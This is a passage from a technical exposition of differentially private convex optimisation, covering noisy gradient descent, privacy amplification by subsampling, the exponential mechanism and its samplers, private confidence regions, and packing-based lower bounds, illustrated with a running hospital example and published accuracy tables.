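The algorithm runs for about $n^2$ steps and returns the last point. Each coordinate of $b_t$ has variance $32L^2\ln(n/\delta)\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. In the running example the standard deviation is about 106, so the noise vector has length about 3,300. The gradient has length at most 1, so a single step is almost entirely noise. The method works because the noise points in a new random direction each time and largely averages out over ten billion steps, while the gradient steps keep moving the point towards the minimiser.

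### Deriving the rate

The derivation is simplest when every step uses the average gradient over all records, $\nabla \hat F(w_t)$. Bassily and colleagues note that this version has the same error guarantee, but each step takes $n$ times as long.

The average gradient has sensitivity $2L/n$, so under zCDP Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate costs $2L^2/(n^2\sigma^2)$ per step. A total budget of $\rho$ for $T$ steps therefore requires

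$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2TL^2}{n^2\rho}.$$

The error analysis follows the distance from $w_t$ to a minimiser $w^*$. Let $G_t = \nabla\hat F(w_t) + b_t$ be the noisy gradient. Moving a point to the nearest point of $W$ never takes it further from $w^*$, so

$$\|w_{t+1} - w^*\|^2 \le \|w_t - w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\langle G_t, w_t - w^*\rangle + \eta^2\|G_t\|^2.$$

The noise has mean zero and is independent of $w_t$. On average, the inner product is therefore $\langle\nabla\hat F(w_t), w_t - w^*\rangle$, which by convexity is at least $\hat F(w_t) - \hat F(w^*)$. The average of $\|G_t\|^2$ is at most $L^2 + d\sigma^2$. Summing over $T$ steps cancels all the distances except the first, which is at most $D$, and dividing by $2\eta T$ gives

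$$\frac1T\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat F(w_t) - \hat F(w^*)\big] \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta(L^2 + d\sigma^2)}{2}.$$

By convexity, the average of the points $w_t$ has a loss no larger than the average of their losses. With the best step size, $\eta = D/\sqrt{T(L^2 + d\sigma^2)}$, its excess empirical risk is at most $D\sqrt{L^2 + d\sigma^2}/\sqrt T$. Substituting the noise variance gives

$$LD\sqrt{\frac1T + \frac{2d}{n^2\rho}} \;\le\; \frac{LD}{\sqrt T} + \frac{LD\sqrt{2d/\rho}}{n}.$$

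The noise term does not depend on the number of steps $T$. Splitting a fixed privacy budget over $T$ steps multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt T$, but averaging over the steps divides its effect by $\sqrt T$. The algorithm can therefore run until the optimisation error $LD/\sqrt T$ is negligible, without losing accuracy.

The remaining term is $D$ times the length of the noise vector that the Gaussian mechanism would add if it used the whole privacy budget on one average gradient. For a linear loss, $f(w,z) = \langle w, z\rangle$, the gradient is the same at every $w$, so an algorithm needs only one noisy average gradient. Minimising the noisy linear function can still give an excess risk of up to $D$ times the length of the noise. Up to constants, the bound for general convex losses is therefore no worse than for linear ones, even though their gradients change from point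 to point. The lower bounds for approximate privacy already hold for linear losses, so the method is optimal up to constants. For small $\varepsilon$, $\rho$ is about $\varepsilon^2/(4\ln(1/\delta))$, and the noise term becomes $LD\sqrt{8d\ln(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n)$, which is the optimal rate with a constant of about 2.8.

This guarantee covers the sample, not the population. Strongly convex losses allow a faster rate.

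### How many steps the hospital needs

With $\rho = 0.0175$, the noise term is 0.0034. The bound is 0.032 after 1,000 steps, 0.011 after 10,000 and 0.0048 after 87,000, where the two terms inside the square root are equal. With 87,000 steps, the noise vector is as long as the longest possible gradient. More steps cannot lower the bound below 0.0034. The bound for output perturbation, with its constants included, was 0.041.

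Each step needs 100,000 gradients, one per patient, so 87,000 steps need 8.7 billion. A smooth loss needs far fewer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, analysed full-gradient steps of fixed size $1/\beta$ without projection. If the start lies within $D$ of the minimiser, their proof bounds the error by

$$\frac{\beta D^2}{2T} + \frac{d\sigma^2}{\beta}.$$

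Because the step size no longer shrinks as $T$ grows, the noise term now increases with $T$. Substituting the zCDP noise variance and balancing the two terms gives $T = \frac{\beta D n}{2L}\sqrt{\rho/d}$. For logistic regression with $\beta = 1/4$, this is about 52 steps, and the error is again 0.0048. Running 1,000 steps at the same step size would raise the bound to 0.046. The right number of steps thus depends on the step size, which makes the method hard to tune in practice.

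These calculations assume that an observer sees every intermediate point. Watkins and Arora review work since 2018 that bounds the privacy loss when the algorithm releases only its last point. For smooth convex Lipschitz losses on a bounded set, with a fixed step size, the privacy loss rises for a while and then levels off, however many steps follow. In 2025 Chien and Li proved a similar result under a weaker condition than smoothness. These results don't improve the optimal rate.

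### What sampling one record buys

Adding noise to one record's gradient gives much weaker protection than adding the same noise to the average of $n$ gradients, because the sensitivity is $2L$ instead of $2L/n$. Random sampling makes up the difference. If an algorithm satisfies approximate privacy with parameters $\varepsilon_0$ and $\delta_0$, then running it on a random $m$ of the $n$ records satisfies approximate privacy with

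$$\varepsilon' = \ln\left(1 + \frac mn\left(e^{\varepsilon_0} - 1\right)\right), \qquad \delta' = \frac mn\,\delta_0,$$

a formula that *Hiding Among the Clones* (2020) attributes to earlier work. The reason is that a given patient's record usually isn't in the sample, and then it has no effect on the output. This is called privacy amplification by subsampling. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gave one method that derives such bounds for several ways of sampling.

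A small chance of inclusion in the sample is not enough by itself to strengthen the privacy guarantee. Steinke gives the example of a sample that contains everybody with probability $p$ and nobody otherwise. Each person's chance of inclusion is $p$, but any informative output reveals that everybody was in the sample. The sample must also stay secret, because a person has only the original guarantee against an observer who knows they were drawn.

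When a single step is private with a small $\varepsilon_0$, running it on one randomly sampled record divides $\varepsilon_0$ by about $n$. Bassily and colleagues add enough noise to make each step private with $\varepsilon_0$ of about $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)})$ before sampling. Sampling reduces this to $\varepsilon/(n\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)})$, using a slightly looser form of the amplification bound. Under advanced composition, the privacy loss over $n^2$ steps grows by a factor of about $n\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$, which offsets the reduction from sampling and leaves a total of order $\varepsilon$. They point out that an earlier variant, which used each record only once, could not achieve an error below order $1/\sqrt n$.

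Their bound on the excess empirical risk is of order

$$\frac{LD\,\ln^{3/2}(n/\delta)\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}.$$

The extra factor $\ln^{3/2}(n/\delta)$ includes one logarithm because the algorithm returns its last point instead of the average. The remaining half power comes from the privacy accounting. The 2014 constants are also large. Even with averaging, the noise level above gives an error of about 0.033 in the running example, ten times the zCDP figure for full gradients. Later accounting methods track the privacy loss of sampled Gaussian noise more precisely, and Yu and colleagues used one to remove a factor of $\ln n$.

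Amplification is weak when a step has a large $\varepsilon_0$. Sampling one record out of 100,000 reduces $\varepsilon_0 = 1$ to 0.000017, but $\varepsilon_0 = 20$ only to 8.5. Sampled steps therefore need noise at least comparable to the length of a gradient, so the algorithm must take many small steps. For the hospital, $n^2$ sampled steps use 10 billion gradients, slightly more than the 8.7 billion for the full-gradient version. With enough records the sampled version uses fewer, because at a fixed privacy level its count grows like $n^2$ and the full-gradient count like $n^3/d$. Kulkarni, Lee and Liu, in *Private Non-smooth ERM and SCO in Subquadratic Steps*, later reduced the count below $n^2$, even for non-smooth losses.

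### Why pure privacy blocks the argument

Under pure privacy, the parameters of the steps add up, so each of $T$ steps gets only $\varepsilon/T$. The noise that protects an average gradient then has length about $2LdT/(\varepsilon n)$. It grows like $T$, where Gaussian noise under zCDP grows like $\sqrt T$. Averaging still gains only a factor of $\sqrt T$, so the bound becomes

$$LD\sqrt{\frac1T + \frac{4d^2T}{\varepsilon^2n^2}}.$$

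The best choice is $T = \varepsilon n/(2d)$, which is 50 steps for the hospital and gives an error of $2LD\sqrt{d/(\varepsilon n)}$, or 0.2, compared with 0.01 at the optimal pure rate. With this accounting, noisy gradient descent has the same rate as output perturbation. Sampling doesn't help, because it reduces the computation per step but not the noise. Bassily and colleagues concluded that a gradient method appears to need advanced composition, which pure privacy does not allow, and they used a different algorithm for the pure case.

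### Comparisons with objective perturbation

For smooth linear models, noisy gradient descent and objective perturbation have the same optimal rate, so only experiments can show which performs better. Practitioners usually run the sampled version with small batches of records and clip each gradient, a method they call differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

Iyengar, Near and colleagues compared several methods on 13 datasets, nine public and four from Uber, in *Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2019). For objective perturbation they used their own Approximate Minima Perturbation. They trained logistic regression with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or $\varepsilon = 1$ when there were more than two classes, and with $\delta = 1/n^2$. Objective perturbation was more accurate than DP-SGD on ten datasets, less accurate on two and tied on one. On the four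 Uber datasets, which had between 4 and 19 million records, the two methods differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues reran the comparison the same year and got the opposite result. They calculated the privacy loss numerically instead of using an upper bound, so their DP-SGD used less noise for the same guarantee. They also reduced the step size during training. The table gives test accuracy on four datasets that both studies used. The third column and the first DP-SGD column are from Iyengar and colleagues, and the last two columns are from Yu and colleagues.

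| Dataset | Not private | Objective perturbation | DP-SGD, upper-bound noise | DP-SGD, calculated noise | Noisy full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 84.8% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 80.4% | 80.9% |
| MNIST, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 91.5% | 71.9% | 68.6% | 87.5% | 88.6% |
| Real-sim, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 93.3% | 73.1% | 66.3% | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| RCV1, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 93.5% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 70.4% | 74.9% |

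The large gap on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has another cause. Iyengar and colleagues trained ten yes-or-no classifiers and split the privacy budget among them, while Yu and colleagues trained a single model for all ten digits. Every private method performed far worse than the non-private model on Real-sim and RCV1, which are text datasets with more than 20,000 features.

Yu and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for the advantage of noisy gradients. The usual bounds for strongly convex losses depend on the smallest curvature in any direction, which can be tiny. On a motor insurance dataset it was 0.000009, while the average over directions was 0.24. They argued that something close to the average curvature governs convergence, because noise pushes the weights in every direction. Their estimate assumes that the noise is large compared with the remaining distance to the minimiser,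 so it is less convincing when the weights are still far away along a flat direction.

Neither 2019 study charged the privacy budget for choosing step sizes and other settings. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, did. DP-SGD uses the data again for every candidate step size. With objective perturbation, the guarantee does not depend on how the solver reaches an approximate minimum, so the solver's step size can be tuned at no privacy cost. The authors fixed the parameters that do affect privacy without looking at the data. They tuned only the step size, set $\delta = 10^{-5}$, and measured test accuracy on Adult and on Synthetic-L, an artificial dataset with 10,000 records and 20 features:

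| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | DP-SGD, tuning not charged | Objective perturbation | DP-SGD, tuning charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.61% | 81.37% | 78.32% |
| Adult | 1 | 83.54% | 83.18% | 82.40% |
| Adult | 8 | 84.19% | 83.99% | 83.66% |
| Synthetic-L | 0.1 | 93.85% | 90.05% | 77.34% |
| Synthetic-L | 1 | 95.25% | 94.50% | 93.15% |
| Synthetic-L | 8 | 95.43% | 95.30% | 95.17% |

Tuning matters most when the privacy budget is small. On Synthetic-L, DP-SGD lost more than 16 points to tuning at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and almost nothing at $\varepsilon = 8$. The search covered step sizes from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-1}$, so someone who already knew a good step size would lose less. Neither method used the tightest available privacy accounting.

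Redberg and colleagues also found a gap in earlier privacy proofs for objective perturbation. These proofs ignored the dependence between the random linear term and the minimiser it produces. Linear-model structure closes the gap, but for other losses the corrected guarantee gets worse as the dimension grows. The privacy guarantee of noisy gradient descent does not depend on the dimension, even for those losses.

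Recent comparisons focus on methods designed for one kind of model. *The Gaussian Mixing Mechanism* (2025) reports higher accuracy and less computation than objective perturbation for the final logistic layer of a neural network, but does not test noisy gradient descent on that layer. *Differentially Private Linear Regression and Synthetic Data Generation with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) compares noisy gradient descent with two specialised methods, AdaSSP and BinAgg, on nine public datasets. AdaSSP adds noise once to the sums that determine the least-squares solution, then solves for the weights. Noisy gradient descent sometimes came close to BinAgg but did not beat it on most datasets, and its accuracy depended heavily on tuning. For regression with a squared penalty, *Differentially Private Truncation of Unbounded Data via Public Second Moments* (2026) reports that methods that, like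 AdaSSP, add noise once to these sums outperform noisy gradient descent when the dataset is large or when the features vary much more in some directions than in others.

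## Sampling a solution at random: the exponential mechanism

Under pure privacy, the bound for noisy gradient descent in the running example is 0.2, while the optimal rate is 0.01. Bassily and colleagues reached the optimal rate by random sampling instead of gradient descent. Their algorithm draws the weights from the whole feasible set, with low-loss weights far more likely than high-loss ones. It is an instance of the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007 as a private way to choose among scored alternatives.

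### The mechanism and its privacy proof

The algorithm draws $w$ from $W$ with density

$$p_S(w) \propto e^{-k\hat F(w;S)}, \qquad k = \frac{\varepsilon n}{2LD}.$$

The total loss is $n\hat F$, so the exponent is $-\varepsilon/(2LD)$ times the total loss. For the hospital, $k = 50{,}000$, so a set of weights whose average loss is 0.0001 higher than another's is about 150 times less likely to be chosen.

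Suppose $S'$ replaces record $z$ by $z'$, and let $h(w) = f(w,z') - f(w,z)$. Writing out both densities and their normalising constants gives

$$\frac{p_S(w)}{p_{S'}(w)} = \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_S}\left[e^{k(h(w)-h(v))/n}\right] \le e^{2kLD/n} = e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The inequality holds because $h$ has Lipschitz constant at most $2L$ and $W$ has diameter at most $D$. The proof uses neither convexity nor smoothness, so it covers the hinge loss and the median, where objective perturbation fails.

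### Peeling away a logarithm

Near-optimal weights fill only a tiny part of a high-dimensional set. With 1,000 weights, halving the distance to the minimiser divides the available volume by $2^{1000}$, so the density must be enough higher at low losses to compensate.

The standard analysis replaces $W$ by a grid of $m$ candidates. Each candidate with excess risk above $a$ has probability at most $e^{-ka}$, so the error is about $(\ln m)/k$. For a grid fine enough to contain a good candidate, $\ln m$ is of order $d\ln(\varepsilon n/d)$, which leaves an extra logarithm in the rate. With the best grid spacing, the bound for the hospital is about 0.1.

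Bassily and colleagues removed the logarithm with a peeling argument. They divided $W$ into thin cones with their tips at the minimiser, and cut each cone into slices. In slice $i$, the total loss exceeds its minimum by between $(i-1)\Gamma$ and $i\Gamma$. A convex loss never becomes less steep on the way out from its minimiser, so no slice is thicker than the one before it. The volume of slice $i$ is therefore at most $(i-1)^d$ times the volume of slice 2. Comparing densities as well gives

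$$\frac{\Pr[\text{slice } i]}{\Pr[\text{slice } 2]} \le (i-1)^d\, e^{-\varepsilon(i-3)\Gamma/(2LD)}.$$

The volume of the $i$th slice grows like a power of $i$, while the density falls exponentially. With $\Gamma = \frac{2LD}{\varepsilon}\big((d+1)\ln 3 + t\big)$, the slices from the fourth onwards have total probability at most $e^{-t}$. So with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, the excess empirical risk is at most $4\Gamma/n$, which is of order $LDd/(\varepsilon n)$. The grid argument compares a huge number of bad candidates with a single good one, whereas peeling compares each bad slice with a good slice that also has volume.

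The constant in this bound is nearly 9, so for the hospital it gives 0.088, hardly better than the grid. Gopi, Lee and Liu (2022), in *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism*, use a sharper bound of $d/k$ on the expected excess risk. To prove this, subtract a constant so that the minimum of $\hat F$ is zero, and let $Z(k) = \int_W e^{-k\hat F(w)}\,dw$. Shrinking $W$ towards the minimiser by a factor $t > 1$ divides volumes by $t^d$ and, by convexity, divides the loss at each point by at least $t$. Hence $Z(tk) \ge t^{-d}Z(k)$, so $k^d Z(k)$ never decreases as $k$ grows. The derivative of its logarithm is $d/k - \mathbb{E}[\hat F(w)]$, so the expected excess risk is at most $d/k$. In the running example this is $2LDd/(\varepsilon n) = 0.02$. The next section gives a lower bound that matches it up to a constant.

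### Why the sampler must be accurate in ratio

Sampling exactly from such a density is intractable for most losses and feasible sets, so algorithms run a random walk whose distribution approaches it. Most guarantees for these walks are in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Pure privacy limits ratios of probabilities, which can be enormous even when the differences are small.

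Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2021), in *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees*, give an example where the target is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The approximation puts probability 0.01 on a sliver of length $0.01e^{-100}$ and spreads the rest evenly. The total variation distance is at most 0.02, yet the density on the sliver is $e^{100}$ times too high. If the sampler had such a spike for one dataset but not for its neighbour, an output on the sliver would reveal which dataset it was. Approximate privacy allows a rare failure like this through $\delta$, but pure privacy doesn't. If the sampler's density is always within a factor $e^{\xi}$ of the target, the guarantee weakens only from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + 2\xi$.

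Bassily and colleagues therefore built a sampler whose output probabilities are close in ratio to those of the exponential mechanism. They enclosed $W$ in a cube, extended the loss to the cube, and added a penalty outside $W$. They ran a random walk on a grid of points in the cube and repeated it until it ended inside $W$, which each run does with probability at least one half. Higher accuracy requires a finer grid, which makes the walk slow.

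Mangoubi and Vishnoi avoided the grid by taking a sample whose total variation error is exponentially small, shifting it by a random vector from a tiny ball, stretching the result slightly and rejecting it if it falls outside $W$. The shift spreads any spike in the sample's density over the ball, and the spike has so little probability that it barely changes the density there. Good samplers take time proportional to the logarithm of the inverse error, so even an exponentially small error is feasible in theory.

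For the hospital, whose feasible set has about a thousand flat faces, their bound still allows more than $10^{24}$ evaluations of the average loss. *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions over Polytopes via a Soft-Threshold Dikin Walk* (2022) gives a faster walk for such sets. For smooth linear models, objective perturbation has the same rate and needs only an ordinary solver.

### Two steps for strongly convex losses

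The factor $k$ allows for the largest difference in loss that one record can make between any two points of $W$. If the loss is strongly convex, most of $W$ is irrelevant, because even a crude private estimate shows roughly where the minimiser is. Bassily and colleagues used this in a method with two steps, each with half the privacy budget:

1. Run output perturbation to get a first estimate $w_0$.
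2. Run the exponential mechanism on the part of $W$ inside a small ball around $w_0$, with $k$ set for the ball's diameter instead of $D$.

The ball depends on the data only through $w_0$, which is already private, so the two steps together satisfy pure privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$.

With the hospital's numbers and a loss with $\lambda = 1$, the noise in the first step has an average length of 0.04 and exceeds 0.048 with probability below one in ten million. The first estimate alone could therefore have an excess risk of about 0.04, which is worse than the 0.02 for the exponential mechanism on all of $W$. Running the mechanism in a ball of radius 0.048 lowers the bound to about 0.004.

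Bassily and colleagues used a larger radius, $3\ln n$ times the average noise length, so that one formula works in every dimension. With that radius the ball would cover the hospital's whole feasible set, and the first step would achieve nothing. Their general bound on the excess empirical risk is of order

$$\frac{L^2 d^2 \ln n}{\lambda \varepsilon^2 n^2}.$$

For losses whose $\lambda$ is of order $L/D$, this is optimal up to the logarithm.

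### A quadratic term and approximate privacy

The error of the exponential mechanism grows with $d$, while noisy gradient descent under approximate privacy has an error that grows only with $\sqrt d$. For eight years nearly all the work that reached $\sqrt d$ relied on noisy gradients. Gopi and colleagues showed in 2022 that the exponential mechanism can reach it too, if the density includes a quadratic penalty:

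$$p_S(w) \propto \exp\left(-k\Big(\hat F(w;S) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2\Big)\right).$$

The pure-privacy proof bounds the privacy loss at every possible output, however unlikely, whereas the new proof analyses how the privacy loss is distributed when the output is drawn from the mechanism. The privacy loss at output $w$ is $kh(w)/n$ plus a constant, so it changes by at most $2kL/n$ per unit of distance. The penalty makes the exponent $k\lambda$-strongly convex, so the outputs are at least as concentrated as a Gaussian with variance $1/(k\lambda)$ in each direction.

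An isoperimetric inequality makes this precise. Let $A$ be a set of outputs with probability $q$, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Then the set of all outputs within distance $r$ of $A$ has probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + r\sqrt{k\lambda}\right),$$

which is the exact value for a half-space under that Gaussian. Now let $A$ be the outputs whose privacy loss is below some threshold. An output with a privacy loss $t$ above the threshold must lie at least $tn/(2kL)$ away from $A$, so such outputs are as rare as they would be under a Gaussian. The same reasoning applies to the lower tail.

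The best way to tell two datasets apart from an output is to check whether the privacy loss exceeds a threshold. The two tail bounds therefore imply that distinguishing $S$ from $S'$ is at least as hard as distinguishing a standard normal variable from one with its mean shifted by

$$s = \frac{2L}{n}\sqrt{\frac{k}{\lambda}}.$$

This is the guarantee of a Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier $1/s$, and it implies zCDP with $\rho = s^2/2$. The bound can't be improved in general, because when the two exponents are $\|w\|^2/2$ and $\|w-a\|^2/2$, the output distributions are Gaussians whose centres differ by $a$.

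If $W$ contains the origin, the excess empirical risk is at most $d/k + \lambda D^2/2$. For a fixed $\rho$, the largest allowed $k$ is $\rho\lambda n^2/(2L^2)$, and the best choice of $\lambda$ gives a bound of

$$\frac{2LD\sqrt{d/\rho}}{n}.$$

With $\rho = 0.0175$ this is 0.0048, compared with 0.0034 for noisy gradient descent after unlimited steps. The penalty is $\lambda = 0.0048$, and $k$ rises from 50,000 under pure privacy to about 418,000, so the distribution concentrates much more on good solutions.

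The same mechanism works for the population. Gopi and colleagues showed that replacing one record moves the output distribution by at most $2L/(\lambda n)$. More exactly, one can pair the random outputs for the two datasets so that their root-mean-square distance is no larger than that. This equals the sensitivity of the exact minimiser, so random sampling doesn't make the solution any less stable. The average gap between population loss and sample loss is then at most $4L^2/(\lambda n)$, and the excess population risk is at most

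$$\frac{4L^2}{\lambda n} + \frac{d}{k} + \frac{\lambda D^2}{2}.$$

With the best $\lambda$, this is the optimal SCO rate under approximate privacy. For the hospital it is about 0.010, with a penalty twice as large as the one for ERM. The argument does not require the loss to be smooth. If the loss is strongly convex, one draw without a penalty is optimal for both ERM and SCO.

Later papers extend the method. *Private Convex Optimization in General Norms* (2022) replaces the Euclidean penalty, as a later section explains. *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization* (2025) uses both the plain and the regularised mechanism for losses that depend on the solution of a second optimisation problem.

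### The cost of drawing one sample

Approximate privacy allows a small total variation error, so sampling takes much less computation. The sampler of Gopi and colleagues alternates between adding Gaussian noise to the current point $w$ to get a point $y$, and drawing a new $w$ from the target density multiplied by a narrow Gaussian centred at $y$. The loss hardly varies across this narrow Gaussian, so the sampler can propose a point from the Gaussian (with the penalty included) and accept it with a probability that depends on the loss.

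An exact acceptance test would need the average loss over all $n$ records. The sampler instead estimates the exponential of a loss difference from its power series, using a random number of terms and a randomly chosen record for each factor. The estimate is unbiased, and each test uses the losses of only a few records.

For SCO the total number of loss evaluations is, up to squared logarithms, of order

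$$\min\left\{\frac{\varepsilon^2n^2}{\ln(1/\delta)},\; nd\right\},$$

or $n\min(n,d)$ when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are constants. The $nd$ option exists because there is no point in raising $k$ once $d/k$ is smaller than the sampling term. ERM has no sampling term and needs the first count. For the hospital the SCO count is about 100 million, but the squared logarithm could multiply it by a thousand. Each evaluation returns a single number, whereas a gradient returns 1,000.

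Gopi and colleagues also proved that this count is nearly the best possible for algorithms that only evaluate losses, even without privacy. Their hard case uses linear losses with random coefficients, and the algorithm has to learn the signs of $d$ unknown averages from queries that each return one noisy number. After $q$ queries the error is at least of order $LD\sqrt{d/q}$, so reaching the sampling term $LD/\sqrt n$ takes about $nd$ queries.

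Earlier samplers were far slower on non-smooth losses. *Faster Differentially Private Samplers via Rényi Divergence Analysis of Discretized Langevin MCMC* (2020) used noisy gradient steps. Gopi and colleagues estimate that this approach would need about $n^4d$ gradient evaluations for ERM with constant $\varepsilon$, while their sampler needs about $n^2$ loss evaluations.

### The limit of noisy gradient descent

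As the step size of noisy gradient descent shrinks to zero, the algorithm becomes a continuous process called Langevin diffusion,

$$dw_t = -k\nabla\hat F(w_t)\,dt + \sqrt2\,dB_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion. For a convex loss, the distribution of $w_t$ settles down to a density proportional to $e^{-k\hat F(w)}$. The exponential mechanism is therefore what noisy gradient descent approaches when its steps are tiny and it runs for a long time.

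Ganesh, Thakurta and Upadhyay (2022), in *Differentially Private Sampling from Rashomon Sets, and the Universality of Langevin Diffusion*, analysed this process concurrently with and independently of Gopi and colleagues. Under approximate privacy, they proved that the whole path is private, so one can stop the process early or publish the intermediate points with no additional privacy loss. This guarantee requires the loss to be Lipschitz and smooth, but not convex. They also proved that for non-convex losses, approximate privacy cannot improve on an error of order $d/(\varepsilon n)$ by more than logarithmic factors, so convexity still matters for accuracy.

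Ganesh and colleagues also reached the optimal rate for SCO under pure privacy, with no logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, from 2021, multiplied the sampling term by $\ln^{3/2} n$, about 39 for 100,000 records. Privacy alone implies that one record changes the expected loss by at most order $\varepsilon$, which leads to a population error of at best $\sqrt{d/n}$, or 0.1 for the hospital. They showed that the mechanism with a mild penalty is much more stable than privacy alone guarantees. For strongly convex losses, they replaced the two-step method with repeated draws from the exponential mechanism on shrinking sets, so output perturbation is no longer necessary. A computer has to take discrete steps, and the number of steps in their bound grows linearly with the dimension, which is worse than for ordinary noisy gradient descent.

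### Confidence regions

The hospital cannot tell from a bound on excess risk how far its private weights might be from the true ones. Chen, Cho and Awan (2026) worked out the distribution of that error for a fixed number of weights and a growing number of records in *Private Confidence Regions for M-Estimation via Exponential Mechanism Asymptotics*.

For strongly convex losses, the random draw moves the weights by an amount of order $1/n$, which is negligible next to the sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$. For other convex losses, the draw adds noise of order $1/(n\sqrt\lambda)$, and the penalty pulls the weights towards zero by an amount of order $\lambda$. The two balance when $\lambda$ is of order $n^{-2/3}$, and both are then of that order. The penalty that minimises the ERM bound is much smaller, of order $1/n$, and is a poor choice for estimating the weights because it leaves noise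 of order $1/\sqrt n$, as large as the sampling error.

Chen and colleagues correct the pull towards zero with a private estimate of the loss's curvature. They prove that the sampling error and the error from the random draw are independent in the limit, so their covariances add. The result is an ellipsoid around the corrected weights. The method splits the privacy budget equally between the draw and two matrices that determine the ellipsoid's shape.

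They tested it on logistic regression with six weights in a ball of diameter 4, aiming for 95% coverage, with a total budget of $s = 0.6$. The table shows how often the region contained the true weights in 1,000 simulations, with the diameter of a ball of equal volume in brackets:

| Records | Ignoring the draw's noise | Exponential mechanism | Noisy gradient descent | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
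| 200 | 2.9% (1.79) | 100% (4.00) | 67.8% (2.86) | 99.7% (3.97) |
| 800 | 0.7% (0.94) | 98.2% (3.42) | 65.5% (1.15) | 100% (3.93) |
| 3,200 | 1.2% (0.48) | 95.0% (1.68) | 84.2% (0.51) | 96.0% (2.17) |
| 12,800 | 3.5% (0.24) | 94.2% (0.74) | 92.9% (0.25) | 93.5% (0.65) |

Confidence regions that ignore the noise from the draw are almost useless, even though in theory this noise eventually becomes negligible. The full method had close to the right coverage with 3,200 or more records, but at 200 records its region was practically the whole feasible set. At 12,800 records, noisy gradient descent came within about two percentage points of the target coverage with a region a third as wide as the full method's, so it may be the better choice for large samples. Objective perturbation ran under a stricter guarantee, pure privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.48$.

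With 42 weights and up to 8,000 records, the regions from the exponential mechanism again filled the whole set. At 32,000 records they had 94.9% coverage, compared with 87.0% for objective perturbation. The exponential mechanism had its clearest advantage on a strongly convex problem, a penalised regression on California house prices with four features. With 400 records, it had 94.9% coverage and a diameter of 1.06, compared with 88.7% and 1.28 for noisy gradient descent.

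The theory assumes exact draws from the mechanism, but the experiments used a 2,000-step random walk with no proven accuracy. The privacy guarantee therefore does not strictly apply to the samples behind these figures, and Chen and colleagues leave a rigorous treatment of approximate samplers to future work.

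## Why no private algorithm can do better: the lower bounds

The error rates of the exponential mechanism and noisy gradient descent are upper bounds on the error of those two algorithms. A lower bound shows that every private algorithm, however long it runs, has at least a certain error on some dataset. For ERM, a linear loss is enough to prove lower bounds that match both rates.

### Linear losses and the direction of the mean

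Let $W$ be the ball of radius 1 around the origin. Let each record $x$ be a vector with entries $\pm 1/\sqrt d$, so it has length 1, and let the loss be $f(w, x) = -\langle w, x\rangle$. Here $L = 1$ and $D = 2$. Bassily and colleagues used this loss for their general lower bounds in 2014. The gradient of the loss is the same at every $w$, so the loss is as smooth as possible, and assuming smoothness cannot improve the rates.

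The average loss is $-\langle w, \bar x\rangle$, where $\bar x$ is the mean of the records. Its minimiser over the ball is $w^* = \bar x/\|\bar x\|$, the direction of the mean, and

$$\hat F(w) - \hat F(w^*) = \|\bar x\|\,\big(1 - \langle w, w^*\rangle\big) \ge \tfrac12\|\bar x\|\,\|w - w^*\|^2.$$

The excess risk is therefore the length of the mean times the error in its direction. Suppose an algorithm adds noise of length $\nu$ to the mean and returns the direction of the result. If the mean is much longer than $\nu$, the direction is off by an angle of about $\nu/\|\bar x\|$ and the excess risk is about $\nu^2/(2\|\bar x\|)$. If the mean is much shorter than $\nu$, the direction is nearly random, but the excess risk is at most $2\|\bar x\|$. The excess risk is largest when the mean is about as long as the noise. In the running example the Gaussian noise has length 0.0034, so a mean of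 length 0.5 leads to an excess risk of about 0.00001, while a mean of length 0.0034 leads to an excess risk on the order of 0.0034.

In the hard datasets, most records cancel out. Each dataset contains $n^*$ informative records and $n - n^*$ padding records, and half of the padding records equal a fixed vector $c$ while the other half equal $-c$. The padding sums to zero, so the mean of the whole dataset is $n^*/n$ times the mean of the informative records. The remaining step is to determine the largest $n^*$ for which no private algorithm can find the direction of the informative records. The excess risk is then of order $n^*/n$.

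### Packing: the bound for pure privacy

Let all $n^*$ informative records be copies of one vector $v$. The minimiser is then $v$ itself. Bassily and colleagues fit as many such datasets as possible next to each other, a method that Hardt and Talwar had applied to private averages in 2010:

1. Choose $K = 2^{d/2}$ sign vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$, each at a distance of at least $1/8$ from all the others. Such a set exists because the cube has $2^d$ corners to choose from. Let $S_i$ be the padded dataset built from $v_i$.
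2. Suppose that a purely private algorithm, run on any $S_i$, returns a point less than $1/16$ away from $v_i$ with probability at least one half. The balls of radius $1/16$ around the $v_i$ do not overlap.
3. $S_1$ and $S_i$ differ in $n^*$ records. Applying the definition of privacy $n^*$ times, one record at a time, shows that the algorithm run on $S_1$ lands in the ball around $v_i$ with probability at least $\frac12 e^{-\varepsilon n^*}$. This is group privacy.
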